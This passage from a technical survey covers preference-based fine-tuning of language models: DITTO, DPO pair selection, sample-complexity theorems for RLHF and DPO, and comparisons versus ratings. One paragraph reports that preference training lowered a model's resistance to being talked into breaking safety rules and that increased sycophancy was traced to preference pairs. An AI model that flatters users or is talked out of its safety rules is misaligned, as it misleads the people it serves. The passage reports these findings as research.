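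The researchers trained Mistral 7B on seven texts by each of 20 authors, and GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, on average about 12 points more than SFT on the same texts. The researchers also asked 16 people to write four example emails each and then choose between outputs without knowing which method produced them. DITTO won 69% of these comparisons, compared with 56% for SFT and 52% for GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt.

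The rejected answers took no human effort, so DITTO got more out of the same human data than imitation did. But it used more computation, with 15 minutes of training compared with two for SFT. DITTO also benefited from generating new rejected answers during training. In a separate test, its win rate fell from 70% to 57% when the researchers generated them all at the start.

DITTO is nevertheless poor evidence for collecting human comparisons. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of outputs from the original model. Training on those pairs improved the model much less than DITTO did with the four demonstrations. Even when the model had first been trained on the demonstrations, matching DITTO took more than 500 judgements. This test used only one person's writing, but the result makes sense. If both answers in a pair are far from what someone wants, choosing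 the better one reveals little about the answer they have in mind.

### Chosen against rejected answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model as Geng and colleagues and used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. When they always rejected the worst answer, improving the chosen answer from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always chose the best answer, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever answer they rejected.

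They also ran further SFT on the chosen answers alone, a baseline that before-and-after studies usually lack. The table shows the results with the best UltraFeedback answers.

| Test | SFT model | More SFT on the best answers | DPO, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 74.3 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
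| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 80.4 |

So when the chosen answers are excellent, imitating them accounts for nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The rejected answers seem to contribute more on TruthfulQA, MMLU and IFEval, where DPO scored three to five points higher.

Pan and colleagues say it is unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than its chosen answers. But in Geng and colleagues' experiment, chosen answers from a model that scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2 helped produce one that scored 36.1. A formula that Pan and colleagues derived suggests how this could happen. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

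π_ref(y|x) × (π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model and the rejected answers both include a worked example half the time, and the chosen answers include one 60% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model includes one 60% of the time, as if it had imitated the chosen answers. With β = 0.1, it includes one 98% of the time, because the exponent magnifies a small difference. The formula cannot explain the 81 headings, because no chosen or rejected answer had 81 headings, so that result depended on how the network generalised.

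The same formula helps explain why studies disagree about which answer matters. When one answer in a pair comes from the model itself, all the new information is in the other. Pan and colleagues found that DPO behaves much like SFT when the rejected answers come from the model and are constantly refreshed. In the experiment with the 3B sibling, the chosen answers came from the model, so the new information was in the rejected ones. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the ideal distribution of rejected answers for this case.

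Other work gives the rejected answer a larger role. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built 21 datasets by sampling many answers to each prompt and scoring them, and reports that the choice of rejected answer was critical. The best one scored about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer can dominate training because the logarithms in the DPO loss amplify its effect.

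Findings on the quality gap between the two answers are more consistent. Geng and colleagues trained on 21 combinations of Qwen models and found that a wider gap helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and widened the gap, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. *Olmo 3* describes GPT-judged pairs in which the rejected answers were deliberately made worse, and reports that these pairs significantly outperformed OLMo 2's preference data. That fits the other results if the answers in many of the older pairs were too similar. The GPT-judged pairs and pairs labelled by model size improved different skills, so Olmo 3 was trained on both.

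### Differences that teach the wrong thing

Two of Geng and colleagues' 21 combinations made the model worse than it had been before DPO. Both used chosen answers from the 72B Qwen model and rejected answers from the 32B or 14B one. During training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. The researchers suspect this harmed the model because even the rejected answers were much better than the 8B model's own, so training was making good behaviour less likely.

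A larger model can also be worse in some respects. Qwen 3B is easier to talk into breaking its safety rules than Qwen 1.5B, with an average resistance score of 58 compared with 71. Training a model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers lowered its resistance score from 90 to 75. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered it, to 79, so the prompts may have caused much of the drop. The rise in sycophancy that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traced to Olmo 3's pairs could have a similar cause.

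Model size is a rough guide even to which answer is correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked pairs of answers, one from a larger model and one from a smaller model, against known answers. Only 18% to 24% of the pairs had one right answer and one wrong one, and in most of the others both were wrong. When only one was right, it came from the larger model about 66% of the time on reasoning problems and 85% to 89% of the time on tasks where the model acts as an agent. In one case, training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to a 3B one's lowered its score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

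Learning from weak pairs would be most valuable to a developer whose model is already the strongest available, because that developer would have no better model to imitate. But the evidence comes from much smaller models. Geng and colleagues trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and neither of the two studies went above that size. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the second study, predicts that the mechanism will hold at larger scales but leaves the test to future work.

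## Theory: how many comparisons are enough

Geng and colleagues' proof shows how a pair of weak answers can improve a model. Other theorists have asked how many comparisons a developer needs before the trained policy comes close to the best possible one. Their theorems describe how fast the error falls as comparisons accumulate and which comparisons reduce it most. None of them gives a number of comparisons that a developer could budget for, and the best-known result shows why.

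### An error bound for a simple reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that a fixed function φ turns each prompt and answer into d numbers, called features, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x,y) = θ* · φ(x,y)

In a language model, φ would be the network without its last layer, and θ* would be the weights of a final layer that outputs the score. Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer fits the weights to n comparisons by maximum-likelihood estimation, as with a real reward model. Feature vectors have length at most L and θ* has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

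Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C × (1/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), where γ = 1 / (2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB))

C is a constant that they do not work out. The full statement has an extra term, which disappears when the comparisons involve every combination of features. The error is the root mean square difference between the estimated and true reward gaps over the compared pairs. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

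The constant γ is the slope of the sigmoid at a reward gap of LB, and it is small when annotators nearly always agree. The better answer wins 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6, so telling the two gaps apart takes many comparisons. With LB = 5, 1/γ is about 150. Because 1/γ is outside the square root, the number of comparisons needed grows with its square, a factor of about 22,600. If annotators were almost evenly split on every pair, the factor would be 16.

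The multiplier depends heavily on details of the proof. Two rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10, and the proof uses 2LB where the statement has LB. Using 2LB raises 1/γ to about 22,000 and the multiplier to about 485 million, so the figure of 22,600 is right only if no two answers' rewards differ by more than 5. But the proof also allows for far more noise in the labels than there would be at such large gaps. In standard large-sample theory, the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/γ, not its square. For example, measuring a single gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if the gap is near zero and about 15,000, or 38 times as many, if it is near 5.

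Even the more favourable figures are no use for planning. Suppose d is 4,096, a common width for a model with about 8 billion parameters. With C = 1 and 1/γ = 150, the bound is about 93 million comparisons to reduce the error to one point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a useful reward model on about 65,000. Real answers probably vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and the bound has to hold in the worst case.

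The assumptions are also strong. They include a fixed φ, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes φ. When Zhu and colleagues allowed nonlinear rewards, their bound gained a term that does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

γ can still help a practitioner choose which pairs to collect. If two answers differ in a single feature, the information a comparison gives about that feature's weight is the slope of the sigmoid times the square of the difference. This product is largest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. Comparisons therefore give little information when the answers are nearly identical or when one is almost certain to win. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that a wider quality gap helped up to a point, although they measured benchmark scores after DPO.

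### An accurate reward model that picks a bad answer

A small average error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with a bandit problem, which is a single choice made repeatedly, in this case among four answers. The policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. The reward depends on only two features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward |
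|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 |
| a2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 |
| a3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 |

Annotators compare a1 with a2 in every record but one, where they compare a2 with a3. The comparisons of a1 with a2 give a good estimate of the second weight, but only the comparison of a2 with a3 gives any information about the first. Although a3 is better by one point, a Bradley-Terry annotator picks a2 27% of the time. If the annotator picks a2 in that single comparison, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive.

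With 10,000 comparisons and B = 2, the estimate of the first weight is about 1.36 instead of −1. This makes the estimated gap between a2 and a3 wrong by 2.36, but adds only 0.024 to the root-mean-square error because only one of the 10,000 comparisons is between those two. Comparing a1 with a2 more often shrinks the error further, so the reward estimate converges in the sense of the theorem. The policy still chooses a1, which is one point worse than a4.

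Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons there are. They state this for any number of comparisons above 1, but their proof only covers numbers above 500. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error on the compared pairs fell while the policy stayed poor.

The example is contrived, since every extra comparison goes to the same unhelpful pair. But a real reward model also has to score kinds of answers that annotators rarely saw, and training against it pushes the policy towards any that it overrates. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar failure when a weak KL penalty let their policy move too far from its starting point.

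### Scoring answers at the low end

Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism as the fix. The developer calculates a confidence range for each answer's reward, then picks the answer whose range has the highest lower end.

Suppose a single comparison in the four-answer example leaves a range of 2.5 points on either side of the first weight. The range narrows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so after 9,999 comparisons the second weight has a range of 0.025 points on either side. The table gives every score relative to a3 because comparisons do not fix a zero point.

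| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Low end of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.04 |
| a2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.14 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The pessimistic policy correctly picks a4, which no annotator compared with anything, because a4's only feature is the one the comparisons measured well.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy's suboptimality is at most the error bound above multiplied by a measure of the data's coverage of the best policy's answers. The data can contain few examples of some kinds of bad answer without harming the policy, because rarely compared answers get low scores. They also prove that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

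Nobody can compute such a range exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty used for InstructGPT has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to the answers that the data cover. This is a good reason to have a penalty, though the theorem gives no guidance on how strong it should be. The theorem also concerns a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer, whereas RLHF adjusts an existing model's probabilities.

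### Ranking several answers at once

OpenAI split its contractors' rankings into pairs to train InstructGPT's reward model. Zhu and colleagues compared this with fitting the whole ranking directly. They assumed the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, an annotator picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, then repeats this with the remaining answers until all are ranked.

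For three answers with equal rewards, the Plackett-Luce model gives each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6. Splitting the order a, b, c into pairs and multiplying the probabilities of the three pairwise results gives 1/8. This calculation treats the results as independent, even though anyone who ranks a above b and b above c has already ranked a above c.

Fitting the whole ranking and splitting it into pairs both converge on the true weights, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's use of pairs. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives the smaller error. Simulations with three random features showed the same advantage, and it was larger for rankings of nine answers than of four. For finite samples, the proven error bound is worse for the whole-ranking method, by a factor that grows as K² for rankings of K answers, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof.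 A developer who already has rankings could therefore try the whole-ranking loss without more labelling, though the gain depends on annotators behaving as the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under suitable assumptions, learning from preferences is only slightly harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though preferences carry less information than rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for every answer it tries, so they put an interface between the algorithm and the annotators to supply that number.

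The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that still fit the data, along with one fixed baseline answer. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new answer, the interface checks whether the functions in the set all give roughly the same reward gap between that answer and the baseline. If they do, it returns that gap without consulting annotators. If they don't, annotators compare the new answer with the baseline many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward gap. It then discards the reward functions that do not fit.

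Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs to try no more answers than it would with true rewards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of human comparisons is proportional to

D² / (α² × g²)

D measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions and is roughly the number of features when rewards are linear. The constant α is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward gaps to win rates, and it has the same role as γ in the earlier bound. The constant g is the size of the reward errors that the algorithm can tolerate. The bound does not depend on the number of answers that the algorithm tries, so a long training run does not necessarily mean more work for annotators.

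This requires that the set initially include the true reward, that the link curve be known, and that annotators judge independently each time they repeat a comparison. In practice, a developer can keep several reward models and pay for labels only where the models disagree.

The same theory implies that asking annotators to rank K answers at once cuts the number of requests by a factor of about K, when K is small. Wang and colleagues suspect that this reduction is an artefact of the Plackett-Luce model, which would require an annotator who sees several copies of the same two answers to judge each pair of copies independently.

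### When comparisons do not settle the best policy

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link curve is unknown, or if it has no minimum slope, as when annotators never make a mistake.

Comparisons from perfect annotators may not be enough to determine which of two policies is better. If the annotators always prefer A to B and B to C, they make the same choices whether the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0.1 and 0. Now consider one policy that always produces B and another that produces A or C with equal probability. The first policy is better under the first set of rewards, with an average of 0.9 against 0.5, but the second is better under the other set, with 0.5 against 0.1.

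When annotators sometimes disagree, their win rates reveal the size of the reward gap between two responses, but only if we know the curve that converts gaps into win rates. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and a policy that produces A 70% of the time and C otherwise averages 2.1, slightly more than the 2 from always producing B. A different curve could fit the same win rates with rewards of 4, 3 and 0. The mixed policy would then average 2.8, less than the 3 from always producing B.

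If a language model could produce A every time, the order alone would be enough. But a developer who trains with a KL penalty also needs the sizes of the gaps, because the optimal probabilities depend on them. The sizes also matter when a model can't control which outcome follows from its actions.

Sometimes no reward function fits the preferences, for instance when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues then aim for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. If the three preferences in this cycle are equally strong, a policy that produces each answer a third of the time qualifies. One can find a von Neumann winner by treating the problem as a game between two copies of the policy, each trying to produce the preferred answer. This approach doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but a policy that usually wins comparisons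 may still give much worse answers when it loses.

### Why offline training needs wider coverage

All these results depend on coverage, meaning which answers the data contain. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage to explain why DPO can do worse than RLHF even when both start from the same human comparisons. RLHF also samples new answers from the model during training, without needing more human labels.

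They assume that the compared answers come from the reference model and define coverage by the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Global coverage requires one constant to bound this ratio for every possible policy and every answer. Local coverage requires this only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is below a set limit.

DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose the earlier example, where the optimal probabilities of the two answers were 88% and 12%, also had a third answer that the reference model never gives, so the data cannot include it. Suppose also that DPO learns rewards for the first two answers that are each just 0.01 too low. With β = 0.5, their probabilities each shrink by 2%, and the missing 2% goes to the third answer. Because the reference model gives that answer zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective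 is minus infinity.

A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the drop in score is finite, but it can still be large. If the third answer had a reward of zero and a probability of 10^−20 under the reference model, the score would fall from 0.72 to about 0.30. The DPO loss would not change, because it depends only on the gap between the first two answers.

RLHF avoids this by measuring the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores always stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Local coverage is then enough. The two guarantees have the same form:

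- For DPO, the loss relative to the best policy is at most proportional to C_global × √ε.
- For RLHF, it is at most proportional to C_local × √ε.

Here ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model, and C_local is never larger than C_global. For a language model, C_global is at least the number of possible answers, which is astronomically large, because some answer has a probability no higher than the average and one of the possible policies always gives that answer. C_local can be large too, since a small KL divergence still allows a large ratio for an individual answer. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF has the better worst-case guarantee, but not how much better it will perform in practice.

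Song and colleagues turned the analysis into a method called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO. It computes the penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy, so it needs no extra labels. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO modestly raised the win rate over DPO, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4B model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8B model. It also reduced the KL divergence for both models, though PPO still had a higher win rate. On the MT-Bench chat test, DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while with HyPO it fell only to 8.09.

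DPO can improve a policy by making answers outside the data more likely. Song and colleagues consider three answers with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the third is missing from the data. Suppose annotators compare the first two and prefer the second. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, which raises the third answer most of all. If the three answers start out equally likely, a moderate shift changes their probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. If the third answer is the best, as Song and colleagues assume, the policy has improved even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The model that wrote 81 bold headings may have extrapolated in much the same way.

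### When the KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that trusting the estimated rewards, which was a mistake in Zhu and colleagues' example, is safe when the objective includes a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function changes each answer's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β). So no answer's probability falls to zero, and one lucky comparison can't make an answer dominate unless the reference model already made it fairly likely.

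The online method uses greedy sampling, without confidence ranges. Each round compares one answer from the current policy with one from the reference model. The developer then refits the preference model by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that would be optimal if that model were exactly right.

It would correct the mistake in the four-answer example. If the reference model gave each answer equal probability, half of the new comparisons would pair a1 or a2 with a3 or a4, whatever the current policy was, so the error in the first weight would soon show up.

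Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows like log T. Earlier work on general preferences, which need not come from a reward, had proved only √T growth. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. For offline data, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best policy grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the older result, so halving the shortfall takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The offline result requires the data to cover only the best policy's answers.

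The log T bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5, about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 485 million when β is 0.05. So the faster rate may not matter at the weak penalties where a developer would most want reassurance. The proof also assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates, and that the developer can switch to the exact optimal policy in every round, which nobody can do with a real language model. Still, in simulations greedy sampling did about as well as more elaborate methods. This suggests that a developer who uses a reasonably strong KL penalty has little reason to add confidence ranges.

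### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating answers costs little compared with paying people to judge them, so a developer could generate many answers to each prompt and send annotators only the most useful pairs. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) work out which pairs are most useful when the developer will train with DPO and must choose every pair before seeing any labels.

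They prove that, with enough data, the shortfall on the RLHF objective is proportional to

trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

The matrix I measures how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects its answers, and Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction. The formula leaves out directions that no comparison can give information about, such as adding a constant to every reward. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, so no other way of using the same pairs would do better by more than a constant factor.

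Suppose there are only two directions, the first matters 100 times as much as the second, and each pair gives information about only one of them. Splitting the labels equally gives a trace of 100/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 202. Giving the first direction ten elevenths of the labels reduces the trace to 121, so the developer would need 40% fewer labels for the same result. Giving the second direction no labels makes the trace infinite.

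The ideal choice depends on the parameters of the best policy, which the developer doesn't yet know. Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead, and prove that the result is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the reference model is from the best policy. They do not calculate this factor for a language model. Their theorem also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the best policy exactly.

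In synthetic tests, choosing pairs with the reference model's parameters did almost as well as choosing them with the true parameters. Picking answers in proportion to their probability under the reference model did badly, and more labels barely helped when that model strongly favoured a few answers. Developers who sample two answers and send them to an annotator risk the same problem, because the two may well be similar.

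Han and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 175 comparisons. Comparisons chosen by their criterion gave higher rewards than arbitrary ones at the same KL divergence. They also trained a 2.8B model on subsets of Anthropic's public preference data, which they drew from a pool of 160,800 pairs. When the subsets were half or 60% of the pool, GPT-4.1 picked the answers of the model trained on chosen pairs more often than those of a model trained on arbitrary pairs. Both models are small by current standards, and arbitrary selection is an easy baseline to beat. The second test also used pairs that had already been collected and labelled, so it doesn't show how much a developer would save by generating a large pool of answers first.

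## Theory: comparisons against ratings and demonstrations

The theorems so far assume that annotators compare answers. A developer could instead ask annotators to rate each answer on a scale, or to write a better one. Exact ratings would be more useful than comparisons.

But people's ratings aren't exact. Collecting comparisons can still be better if people make fewer mistakes when comparing, if they use the rating scale in a distorted way, or if comparing is so much quicker that they can make many more judgements on the same budget.

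### Comparing is not rating twice

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured mistakes and speed on seven tasks. For each task, they recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

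| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
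| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so their error figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. If people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads, the two error columns should be about the same. Comparing gave fewer errors on every task, which suggests that people judge a pair in some other way. The gap was smallest for taglines, though, the task most like judging a chatbot's answers.

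Fewer errors per judgement don't by themselves make comparisons the better method, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately n judgements can recover the true scores of d items. With ratings, the mean squared error per item is d × σ² / n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rating noise. With comparisons it is also proportional to d / n, so collecting more data shrinks both errors at the same rate and never changes which method is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up, states that the better method depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the true scores.

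The theory is too loose to determine where the switch happens. If every true score lies within one standard deviation of zero, measured in units of the comparison noise, the constant for comparisons could be anywhere from about 0.00002 to 10,000. Shah and colleagues sensibly advise running a small pilot on items with known answers to measure both kinds of noise.

### Annotators who bend the scale

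This analysis assumes that ratings are right on average. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, drop that assumption. In their model, an annotator who sees an answer with true reward r reports

rating = h(r, ε)

where ε is random noise. The average rating, h(r) for short, can differ from r, but it must rise whenever r rises. The annotator therefore bends the scale without changing the order of the answers. The developer doesn't know about the distortion and treats the ratings as rewards.

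In the paper's main example, true rewards run from 0 to 1 and h(r) = r². Answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03. If each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 356 ratings of each answer for the gap to be twice its standard error, compared with 32 without the distortion. The same distortion widens gaps at the top of the scale. Answers worth 0.8 and 0.9 get average ratings of 0.64 and 0.81, so about 11 ratings of each are enough.

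Ji and colleagues draw three conclusions about how the suboptimality of the learned policy changes with the number of judgements, n:

- With ratings and partial coverage, where the data need include only the best answer to each prompt, the loss may never shrink, even with pessimistic estimates.
- With ratings of every answer, the loss in the r² example falls no faster than n^(−1/4).
- With unbiased Bradley-Terry comparisons that cover the best answers, it falls as n^(−1/2).

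Halving the loss takes 16 times as much data at the n^(−1/4) rate and 4 times as much at the n^(−1/2) rate. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much at the first rate and 100 times as much at the second.

The slow rate comes from the flat part of the curve. If one answer is worth 0 and another is worth x, their average ratings differ by only x². The error in an average of n ratings shrinks like 1/√n. The developer therefore can't reliably tell the answers apart until x² is larger than about 1/√n, or x is larger than about n^(−1/4).

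### How far the proofs go

This argument is sound when the noise is equally large everywhere and both answers are near the bottom of the scale. The published proof instead places the answers at 0.5 and 0.5 + σ × n^(−1/4), where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The curve r² is not flat near those values. With 10,000 ratings and σ = 1, the answers are worth 0.5 and 0.6 and get average ratings of 0.25 and 0.36. With the noise in Ji and colleagues' example, that gap is about ten times its standard error, so the developer would almost never choose wrongly. The proof relies on a smoothness condition that r² does not satisfy.

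The example also fails if the answers are moved towards zero, because its noise, r² × ε|ε|, vanishes along with the reward. A developer who picked the answer with the higher average rating would see the loss fall as n^(−1/2). So although distorted ratings can slow learning to the n^(−1/4) rate, the paper's example doesn't show it.

The flat part matters only if it covers answers the developer needs to tell apart. An annotator whose ratings follow r² gives bad answers similar scores, which is harmless if better answers are available. But if an annotator gives every decent answer nearly full marks, the same calculation gives the slow rate for the good answers, which a developer most wants to separate.

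The result for partial coverage comes from noise in the ratings and has little to do with bias. Its proof assumes n² possible answers and n ratings. About half the ratings go to the best answer, and the rest are spread so thinly that most of the other rated answers have only one rating each. Because the noise has thicker tails than a normal distribution, one of these answers eventually gets a rating high enough by chance to overcome the pessimistic penalty. Ji and colleagues show that a penalty designed for the actual shape of the noise fixes the problem, although a developer would rarely know that shape.

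Comparisons have no proven advantage in this case. Ji and colleagues adapt their guarantee for comparisons from a theorem by Zhu and colleagues, and it weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With n² answers, the bound increases with n, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also has large constants. For one prompt with 100 possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor 1/γ is about 22,000.

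### What happens when comparisons are biased too

Ratings without distortion can also reach the n^(−1/2) rate, so the advantage of comparisons comes from assuming that only ratings are biased. Ji and colleagues therefore consider an annotator who compares answers using the same bent scale:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(h(r(a)) − h(r(b)))

They take two answers with average ratings between 0 and 1, and ask how many judgements it takes to identify the better one with a given confidence. They report that

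(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25 × σ²

where σ² is now the variance of the noise in a rating. Ratings would then need fewer samples whenever the variance is at most 4.

The constant is wrong, but the reversal still holds. For close answers, the last formula in the proof tends to σ²/16, not σ²/4, and it relies on an incorrect rearrangement of a standard probability bound. A direct calculation shows that ratings need fewer samples than comparisons when the rating variance is below about 1. Suppose the average ratings of two answers differ by a small amount Δ. With n ratings, half for each answer, the estimated gap has a standard error of 2σ/√n. With n comparisons, the better answer wins a share of about 1/2 + Δ/4. That share has a standard error of 1/(2√n), which corresponds to an error of 2/√n in the gap. The two methods are therefore equally good when σ = 1.

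The theorem seems to favor ratings partly because it assumes very noisy comparisons. Ratings that stay between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, while annotators comparing answers at most 1 apart under Bradley-Terry prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time. If they instead do so 99.3% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 5, comparisons need fewer samples than ratings for close answers once the rating noise exceeds a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators' rating noise could plausibly be above or below that threshold.

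### From practical success back to low bias

Ji and colleagues use the reversal to argue that real comparisons are probably less biased than real ratings. They reason that comparisons would have no advantage if both were equally biased, yet comparisons do better in practice.

This argument becomes circular if the success of comparisons is the only evidence that they have low bias, and their low bias is then used to explain that success. Ji and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that milder bias and noise might explain the success. But they also cite separate studies in which people chose fairly accurately among a few items, which gives the explanation some independent support.

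The premises are a bigger problem. InstructGPT's success shows that a training method that included comparisons worked, but OpenAI did not report training an equivalent model on ratings of the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from the chip company Nvidia, still found no good evidence that either kind of data was better for training reward models, because no public dataset had both for the same answers. Nvidia added comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, and the results gave no reason to discard ratings. The best reward model combined the two training methods and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, ranking first among more than 140 models.

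Unequal bias is only one possible explanation. Comparisons could outperform equally biased ratings if the ratings were noisy enough, or if each comparison took much less time.

The theorem covers only a single annotator, but comparisons might also help when several annotators differ in strictness. If a strict person gives answer A two points out of five and a generous person gives answer B four, B looks better even if both people prefer A. Having either person compare the two answers avoids this. But a developer could also have each person rate both answers and use the difference between the ratings, which would remove any constant strictness or generosity.

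### Are people more consistent when they compare?

People use rating scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements as both ratings and pairwise comparisons. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed more closely with the consensus when they compared pairs, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The improvement was modest, and the study did not involve text.

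The most relevant test on language model answers is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three possible pairs or scored the three answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. The 51 lawyers made about 1,500 judgements of each kind. Comparisons favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.7.

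Length probably explains much of this result, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers reversed the lengths in 300 further comparisons and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers, above chance, was associated with length. Removing that portion would reduce the 66.9% to about 56%, close to the uncorrected figure for rubrics. This could correct too much, since longer legal answers may be better. Rubrics also differ from plain ratings. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics may have missed the differences that the prompts had created. Eight language models acting as judges also recovered the intended order better by comparing, so the effect isn't limited to people.

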